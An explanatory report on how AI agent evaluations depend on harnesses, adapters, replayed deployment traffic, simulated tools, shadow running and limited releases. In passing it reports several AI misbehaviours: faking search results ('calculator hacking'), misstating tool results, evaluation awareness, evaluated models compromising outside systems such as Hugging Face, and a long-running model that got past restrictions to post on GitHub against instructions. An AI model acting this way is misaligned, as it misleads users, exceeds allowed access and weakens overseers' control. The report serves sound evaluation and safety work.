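Agents often give different results when rerun with nothing changed, so part of a gap between two harnesses may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, then repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software tasks, a repeat changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%.

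Most of these changes cancelled out, and no harness led consistently across the seven models. In a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code's and mini-SWE-agent's average scores over four models differed by 0.2 points (90% interval: −0.9 to 1.2).

The comparison closest to METR's test used Claude Opus 5.5, which ran through Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, it passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about two points ahead of the others, a lead that wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's own harness gave its model no clear advantage on the hard tasks either.

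A single run can easily mislead, because a difference between harnesses may be significant in one run but not when runs are combined. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

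Noise could account for much of the SWE-Bench Mobile result. As with the refund disagreements, only tasks with different results in the two harnesses count. If the one task that Opus 4.5 completed in OpenCode was also among the six it completed in Cursor, the split is five to zero. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time by chance if the harnesses were equally good. If it was a different task, the split is six to one, and the probability is 12.5%. The data are therefore consistent with a sixfold difference or a much smaller one.

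The ARC-AGI-3 gap is far too large and consistent for this explanation. If the harnesses were equally good, the Provider Adapter would be very unlikely to score at least 36 points higher at all six effort settings.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* also found some smaller harness effects that remained after its checks, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

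### How well the evaluator connects the harness

A harness can also score badly because of a faulty *adapter*, the software that connects it to the benchmark. A coding benchmark usually expects a patch (a file listing changes to the code), while a general-purpose assistant may finish with a chatty message and leave its changes in a folder.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software tasks through a minimal adapter and through a complete one, three times each. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the complete one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* quotes 19.1% and 73.4% for this comparison, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

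Most of the difference came from patches that the benchmark couldn't apply, rather than from how well the agent wrote code. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the submitted patches failed to apply. Among those that did apply, about 62% solved the task. The complete adapter collects changes directly from the code folder, whatever the agent writes in its last message, and under 1.5% of its patches failed to apply.

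Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses running the same model. With complete adapters, the harnesses scored between 62.9% and 73.1%. The adapter made about five times as much difference as the choice of harness. An evaluator who connects a familiar generic harness well and a product badly could easily mistake her own error for a weakness of the product.

Internet access can have a similar effect in the opposite direction, because the answers to many coding tasks are public. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. If the two harnesses in the SWE-bench Pro comparison differed in web access, copied solutions could account for part of the 9.5-point gap.

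### What 0.3% of the variance means

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. They then ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a harness called Pi, with no network access except to the model. They divided the variance in individual passes and failures among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of variance |
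|---|---|
| The task | 31.7% |
| The model | 2.65% |
| The harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, such as variation between runs | 65.0% |

The harness's share of the variance in this table looks negligible, but so does the model's, and which model a customer buys still matters. Each attempt either passes or fails, so most of the variance comes from task difficulty and luck, and even large differences between averages account for little of it. Here, the three harnesses' average scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, and the three models' from 88.5% to 97.1%.

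The SWE-bench Pro gap would also look tiny on this scale. If half of all attempts used a harness that solves 45.9% of tasks and half used one that solves 55.4%, the harness's share of the variance would be:

(0.095 / 2)² / (0.5065 × 0.4935) ≈ 0.9%

A share of 0.3% can therefore still mean differences of several points, which can change a model's rank on a leaderboard. Most of the difference in this experiment came from one model, Inkling, which solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points.

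The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would score higher in its vendor's own product. All three harnesses accept models from any company, so none of the models ran in a harness tuned for it. The scores were already close to the maximum, so a better harness could have raised them only slightly.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters at least as much as the model on long tasks, when the models are similar in ability. They say an experiment that varies both would refute this if it found larger differences between models than between harnesses. Dan and colleagues did find larger differences between models, but mainly because Inkling was weaker than the other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Those two differed by less than a point on average, about as much as their scores moved between harnesses. This result doesn't refute the claim, largely because the claim excludes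 models of unequal ability, but many buyers are choosing between such models.

### Whether models keep their order

Moving to a generic harness can lower some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from a 50-task version of SWE-bench, where models moved from a specialised coding harness to a general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, a loss of 34 points each, while o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

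Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n)

Here M, T and H are the variances due to lasting differences between models, to some models suiting some tasks, and to some models suiting some harnesses, respectively. E is the remaining variance and n is the number of tasks. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't lower the agreement, because only uneven help adds to H.

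A bigger test may not settle the ranking. As n grows, the formula's T/n and E/n terms shrink towards zero, and the agreement approaches M / (M + H). If M and H are equal, the agreement between two harnesses will never exceed 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. To raise it further, she would have to run the models in more harnesses and average the results.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that agreement between harnesses ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. An evaluator could probably rank models in whichever harness was convenient when agreement was near the top of that range, but near the bottom, another harness would often produce a very different ranking. The individual estimates are uncertain because many benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

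Differences between the tasks may therefore explain the conflicting findings about harnesses. METR's tasks, phone-app features and puzzle games may depend on the harness to different degrees, and no single figure for the effect of a harness will apply to all of them.

### What the harness does for the model

The variation arises partly because harnesses do different amounts of work for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who audited the ComtradeBench data-collection benchmark, define three levels of help.

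| Level | The harness | The model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits | Fills in a template |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Only provides the tools | Does everything else |

L0 is the production set-up from the audit, in which the models tied, and L2 is the repaired one, which separated them. L1 was meant to isolate the choice between retrying and skipping, but the models never chose to skip in 120 attempts, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The L1 results still suggest that the weakest models' zeros at L2 weren't due to making that choice badly.

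At these levels, a more helpful harness narrows the gap between models' scores. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness lacked help that models needed. A player has to remember the rules it has inferred, but the harness kept discarding that reasoning. A coding agent is probably hurt less by poor memory because it can reread the files it has changed.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* offers some support for this. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten long conversations, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run. The other two harnesses, which do shorten them, lost at most one task that way. But they also failed most of those 11 tasks, so shortening the conversations wouldn't have helped mini-SWE-agent much.

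### The case for a common harness

A common harness gives every model the same tools, instructions and limits, so differences in the harness can't explain a difference in scores. A vendor can't raise its model's ranking by assigning more engineers to its harness. If the harness is simple and public, other researchers can also repeat the test and see what the model had to do.

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on the grounds that it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. On this view, a model that needs its vendor's memory features has a real limitation, and a harness that supplies them would hide it.

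News coverage of Astra shows how easily a comparison goes wrong without a common harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

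The main objection is that identical conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Gorinova and colleagues make the same point about tools, which a model may have learned to use differently from how the test requires. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

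Defenders of a common harness can accept this and still use one if they limit their claims to that harness. They can also test the models in other harnesses. If three quite different harnesses give the same ranking, readers have much better reason to attribute it to the models.

### The case for the product's harness

Customers buy a model and a harness together, and their results depend on both. If the harness cuts off long answers or drops the start of a conversation, the customer gets worse results, however capable the model is. Testing the whole product also avoids having to work out how much the model and the harness each contributed. According to Hardy and colleagues, benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and harness with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from their harness.

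Cost is another reason to test the product. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that, on the hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A customer who chose a model by its score in a generic harness could badly misjudge the bill. The harness can matter for safety too, as OpenAI has reported from its own tests.

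OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on evaluations that keep the reasoning and use compaction, because those settings best match ChatGPT and Codex. That is sound advice for someone choosing between OpenAI's products, but those settings also triple OpenAI's score. If each vendor picks the settings for its own model, a buyer learns which vendor offers the better package but can't tell whether the model or the software around it made the difference.

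A product's score also goes out of date quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research showing that popular coding harnesses release more than two versions a day, so a customer who installs the product a month after a test will run a slightly different version. But old versions don't always perform worse. In the paper's own tests, a year-old release of Claude Code came within one task of the current one on the hard set.

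### Choosing a harness for the question

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, and each goes wrong when it uses its preferred harness for the other's.

| Question | What to run |
|---|---|
| Which model does best under the same conditions? | Every model in one named harness |
| Does that order hold more generally? | Every model in several harnesses |
| How well does this product work? | The product's own harness, at a fixed version with its default settings |
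| How much does the product's harness add? | One model in both harnesses, with repeat runs of each |
| Could this model do the task in any set-up? | The strongest harnesses available, with memory and tools |

ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side, so readers can pick the one that fits their question.

Suppose the refund shop is choosing between two models. In a generic loop, model A handles 80% of test requests correctly and model B 76%. In the shop's harness, A scores 83% and B 88%, and repeat runs differ by about a point. The shop should choose B, because its customers will only deal with the model inside the shop's harness. If the shop planned to rebuild that harness next month, B's lead would be much weaker evidence for choosing it, and the shop should test both models again once the new harness was ready.

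A generic harness is riskiest for the last question in the table, where a low score may reassure people worried about what a model could do. METR's comparison supports using simple harnesses for two models on METR's own tasks. But GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness would have been a poor estimate of its limits, since two changes to how the harness handled memory raised the score to close to 100%.

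## Replayed traffic and incidents from deployed systems

The harness comparisons all used tasks chosen for testing. The developer of a product already in use also has a record of what its users asked. The developer can give those requests to a new model before release, forecast how often the model will misbehave, and check the forecast after release. OpenAI has tried this on several versions of ChatGPT, and its study includes a way to tell how much of the forecast error comes from the test software.

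### Forecasting from old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in software that imitates production.
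3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and freeze the result as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same prompts and compare the rates.

If the refund shop did this, it would cut off each of last month's conversations at a customer's message, such as the complaint about the leaking kettle, and let its new assistant answer. If 12 replies in 10,000 promised a refund the shop doesn't owe, the shop would forecast 120 such replies per 100,000.

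A deployment simulation uses the real candidate model but replaces everything around it with a stand-in, including the software that serves the model and any tools it calls. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5 to grade the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They left out business accounts, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files, so their results cover only part of what OpenAI's customers do.

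### Separating the pipeline from the inputs

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2. In 200,000 conversations, about as many as the team had from GPT-5.2, the predicted rate would give three or four cases and the actual rate about 70, so chance can't explain the gap.

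The remaining explanations are that the test pipeline differed from production, or that GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users, whose conversations supplied the openings. To distinguish between these, Williams and colleagues took conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again. In a *same-model replay* like this, the model and the source of the inputs both match production, so any difference in rates beyond sampling error comes from the pipeline.

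| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own traffic, against GPT-5.4 in production | Model and source of inputs | The test pipeline |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Model and pipeline | The shift in inputs |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, against GPT-5.4 in production | Model | The whole forecast error |

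The first two errors multiply to give the third:

forecast / production = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / production)

Suppose the shop forecasts 20 false promises per 100,000 replies, the same-model replay gives 40, and production shows 80. The inputs and the pipeline each make the forecast too low by a factor of 2, so together they make it too low by a factor of 4. If production had shown 20 instead, the two errors would have cancelled. The forecast would have been exactly right even though the pipeline doubled the true rate, and the shop might have trusted that pipeline next time.

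For GPT-5.4, the pipeline caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect pipeline, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the pipeline must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats the finding as good news, because a company can usually improve its own pipeline more easily than it can predict how users will change. This reasoning seems right for the serving software but is less reassuring for tools such as web search, whose results change as the world does.

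Before releasing a new model, a developer can check the replay pipeline by replaying the current model on that model's own traffic. The new model can't be used for this check because it has no traffic yet. If the behavior rates in the replay don't match those in production, the pipeline is causing the error, and the next forecast will probably be wrong for the same reason.

A same-model replay can't expose a bad grader, because the same grader scores both the production responses and the replayed ones. It also compares only rates, so unlike an input-by-input comparison of two components, it doesn't show whether production and the test pipeline handle a given conversation the same way.

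### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They tested both on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

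Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were on extremist content, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe, so the prompts predicted no change. Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 correctly and the prompts 9.

The percentages are also based on only thirteen cases. The two methods differed on just five of the larger changes, and the simulation was right on all five. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence favours the simulation but is not conclusive.

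Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting about 15 or 7 when the true rate is 10. The GPT-5.4 forecasts varied widely in accuracy, as this selection of rates per 100,000 replies shows.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
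| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Assuming that the new model will behave exactly like the old one takes much less work, and the simulation did no better overall. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed count, so common behaviours dominate it. The simulation's gain on tool results and its loss on made-up facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

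OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation gave the better forecast for 8. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor on these behaviours, and nobody knows before release which behaviours they will be. However, the simulation can provide advance warning of a problem, which a forecast of no change cannot. For example, it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

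OpenAI was testing its own method, and it owns the models, the graders and the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study on the same data. The team registered its predictions and statistical tests in advance, but it revised the predictions once. It filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the pipeline after GPT-5.4's release, and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in the figures for the other methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. After the corrections, the simulation's rate forecasts beat those from the challenging prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours, down from 8, and the team warns against treating that result as confirmatory.

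The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team established afterwards that the automated search would have found it before that release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the same method then badly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4.

Replaying traffic can't reliably measure rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its version of the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

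### Whether the model can tell

Another advantage of replayed conversations over invented test cases is that models find them harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but for 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of conventional evaluations. It recognised those mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

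A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator who correctly copies every rule and threshold in a product could therefore still get misleading results if her inputs look artificial. Simulated traffic doesn't match real traffic perfectly. References to being in an alignment evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's private reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

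### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. The team tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people let researchers publish in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were worse, with an average error factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Still, the team used WildChat to predict correctly which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

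Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present this method as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. Anyone who can query a model can use it, which gives outside researchers a better starting point than those who studied COMPAS had. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, and the team checked its forecasts only against ChatGPT, so the method may work less well for other companies' products. It also provides little evidence about agents that use tools.

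### Simulating the tools

An agent's next step often depends on what a tool returns. In a coding task, the agent may read files, run tests and fetch web pages hundreds of times, and an evaluator usually can't restore all the files, test environments and pages to their earlier state. The evaluator also can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, because it might cause the harm the evaluation is meant to predict.

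Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A language model judge saw two versions of a record that differed only in the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

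With the basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- The original record, so that a repeated call could get the same result as before, including any network failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them.
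- Read-only access to network services.

Each addition that the team tested seemed to help, and with all of them the figure rose to 49.5%.

That is very close to parity, but it was measured with only one judge, after the team had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge. The real records also came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. The judge apparently didn't detect this difference, so it may have been rather insensitive.

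A convincing tool response can also be wrong. If the refund shop simulated its payment tool, the simulator might return a correctly formatted confirmation for a customer whose card had expired. A judge would see nothing odd, even though the real assistant would have had to handle an error.

A same-model replay is a more direct test because it measures whether the agent behaves the same way as it did in production. OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4's own Codex traffic through the model with simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour matched production "just about, within error bars". The approach looks workable for coding agents, at least on tasks for which OpenAI had saved the complete code.

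### An evaluation without the product's safeguards

Letting a model act during a test can harm systems outside the test. During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models compromised outside systems, including parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Neither was running as a product. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they lacked the deployed cybersecurity safeguards, the product's system prompts, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. Some runs also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and the chance of out-of-bounds behaviour could rise with the amount of reasoning. Removing safeguards made sense because the evaluations were meant to find out what the models could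 do and so which safeguards a release would need (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. It reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with a production harness and system prompt instead of the light, generic prompts used for research models. In the report's fuller account, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and attributes the result to the Codex harness, but an earlier passage refers to the ChatGPT harness.

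OpenAI's description gives only the ratio, so a 100-fold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The wording "can fall" also allows for smaller drops in some settings. Gertler and colleagues point out that the developer itself reported the result, and that one evaluation doesn't establish a general multiplier for safety.

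Even so, the direction of the difference is what one would expect from a test that leaves out safeguards, and the difference is large enough that treating a research model's rate of misbehaviour as a product's could mislead. It would also be a mistake to treat a reassuring figure for Codex as evidence about a model that runs without Codex's safeguards. In July 2026 such a model had a route to other people's computers, so the stripped-down configuration was the relevant one for assessing the risk OpenAI was running that month.

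### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a new version receives live requests alongside the current one and makes its own decisions but doesn't act on them. The shop's customers would get the current assistant's answers, and the shop would log what the new assistant would have done.

This removes much of the error in a replay. The requests are current, so there is no shift from an earlier period. If the new version runs on the production servers and reads the production database, much of the pipeline is real too. The shop also gets two decisions on every request and can compare them directly.

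But nobody carries out the new assistant's decisions, so they don't change the records it uses for later claims. Suppose a customer with no earlier refunds makes two valid $60 claims in a week. The current assistant scores both at 0.7 and sends them to staff, who haven't ruled on either by the end of the week. The new assistant scores both at 0.9 and decides to pay the first. When the second claim arrives, the database still shows no refunds, so it decides to pay that one too. Had it been in charge, the first payment would have used up $60 of the $100 limit, and it would have referred the second claim to staff.

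Replayed conversations have the same problem. If the new assistant would have asked for a photo of the kettle and the current one didn't, the customer never sends one. From then on, the new assistant is answering a conversation it wouldn't have had. An agent runs into this problem as soon as it tries to change something, because the shop must then either block the action or simulate its result.

Shadow running can also cause harm. A request to an outside website can carry private information even if the agent changes nothing, so the shop has to restrict what the new version can send as well as what it can write.

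### Limited release

A limited release lets the new version act, but only for a small group of users. It is the first check in which the version's actions have real consequences. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes relying on a limited release for a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

While a small group of employees used the model under monitoring, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its deployment evaluations hadn't captured. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that step, but this one kept trying for an hour until it got past the restrictions and published its results on GitHub.

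OpenAI's existing evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods and stop when they meet an obstacle. The company also found its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Replaying old traffic might not have revealed this, because people don't give a model days of work until one can do it. Williams and colleagues similarly warn about their own method, which they tested only on releases without a sudden jump in capability.

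OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of checking each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

According to a footnote, a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the misbehaviour doesn't recur, the new safeguards may have worked, or the model may have behaved well by chance. Replaying the same situations several times with the old safeguards would show how often the misbehaviour recurs without the new ones, and so how much of any reduction is due to them.

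Limited release worked here because the behaviour was conspicuous and people were watching for it, but it can miss subtler faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to small "canary" groups first, but none of these steps caught the bugs.

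The first bug initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A canary group that sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of missing the bug. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so relatively few users got bad answers, and a small group was even less likely to include one of them. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the fault from Anthropic's evaluations.

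### Why a fidelity check expires

Anthropic's first bug also shows how a product can change after a check. On 29 August, more than three weeks after the bug appeared, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A stand-in that closely matched the product in early August might have been a poor match by the end of the month, even though the model was the same.

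The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator who checked her stand-in on one of those platforms could not have assumed that the result held on Anthropic's own platform.

Another bug, in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly irrelevant details, including whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Even the developer's test version of the product may not reproduce a bug like this.

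Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the harness. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the models themselves did not cause the problems. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, it told the model to write shorter messages, which hurt its coding.

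These changes overlapped. For someone using Claude Opus 4.6 at the default setting, they produced this sequence:

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Until 4 March | High reasoning effort |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort, with the bug |
| 7 to 10 April | High effort, with the bug |
| 10 to 16 April | High effort |
| 16 to 20 April | High effort, with the instruction to be brief |
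| From 20 April | High effort |

The product had five configurations in less than seven weeks, counting only the changes Anthropic described. A comparison made on 1 March would have been out of date three days later. The bug made the product resemble a cruder stand-in because it discarded the model's earlier reasoning, as the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games does.

None of this affected the API. An evaluator who ran Opus 4.6 through the API in her own harness would have seen no decline, and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems either, in its evaluations or in its employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the problems harder to reproduce. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic measured its effect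 only later, when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place.

Anthropic's remedies were mostly meant to keep its tests close to the product. After the 2025 bugs, it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 bugs, it promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, introduce risky changes gradually, and monitor them for longer.

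OpenAI's data suggest that the rate of a behaviour often changes during a single model's deployment. For the typical behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The data don't show the cause, but updates to the system prompt and changes in what users asked could both contribute.

The refund evaluator can watch for drift by keeping her stand-in frozen and sending the same 300 requests to the shop's assistant every week. If the two disagree on 12 requests in March and 27 in April, something on the shop's side has probably changed, provided she has reset the customer records and knows how much the assistant's answers vary between identical runs. But 300 requests sent in new sessions would never have triggered the Claude Code bug, which occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour.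 Her weekly set should therefore include some conversations that she starts, leaves idle and returns to, as customers do.

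## How to label a stand-in in an evaluation report

After checking a stand-in against the shipped system, an evaluator still has to report the findings to readers, many of whom will see only the score. Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting what ran in an evaluation, all of which improve on a percentage alone, but they mostly describe only the tested system. Readers of a stand-in's score also need to know which product the stand-in represents and how often the two would have decided differently.

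### What the existing formats record

An accidental substitution led to the checklist at the end of the CASCADE audit. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask authors who test a component alone to show that the same component runs inside the full system, by comparing outputs record by record. Authors should also show that each stage received the kind of input it is meant to handle. Two further items cover hidden state and the thresholds and scores behind each decision. The other seven cover the test data and how authors choose thresholds and count outcomes such as referrals. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say none of the ten items requires an extra experiment. But an outsider can't complete the component check, because she has only her own version.

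Two other proposals, with almost the same name, describe the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ask for a Harness Card covering seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Scheduling includes the rules for retrying, escalating and stopping, and governance includes permissions and human approval. Zhang's team also ran three models of similar ability in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Changing the harness for a given model changed scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness.

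*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a HarnessCard with eight required fields. The card includes much of the same information and adds the test protocol, including the number of runs and how variation between them is handled. The paper also examines which parts of the harness 63 selected works emphasise. Permissions and other governance were a main subject in 9 of 25 engineering notes and similar documents, but in only 5 of 38 papers and benchmarks. The selection doesn't represent the whole field, but the counts suggest that people who read only papers learn little about rules like the shop's account limit, which a stand-in can easily lack.

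Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, instead propose publishing a record of every run (a "rollout"), the rule used to score these records, and a list of what that rule ignored. They audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. When they regraded saved outputs under different scoring rules, scores changed by as much as 20.9 percentage points.

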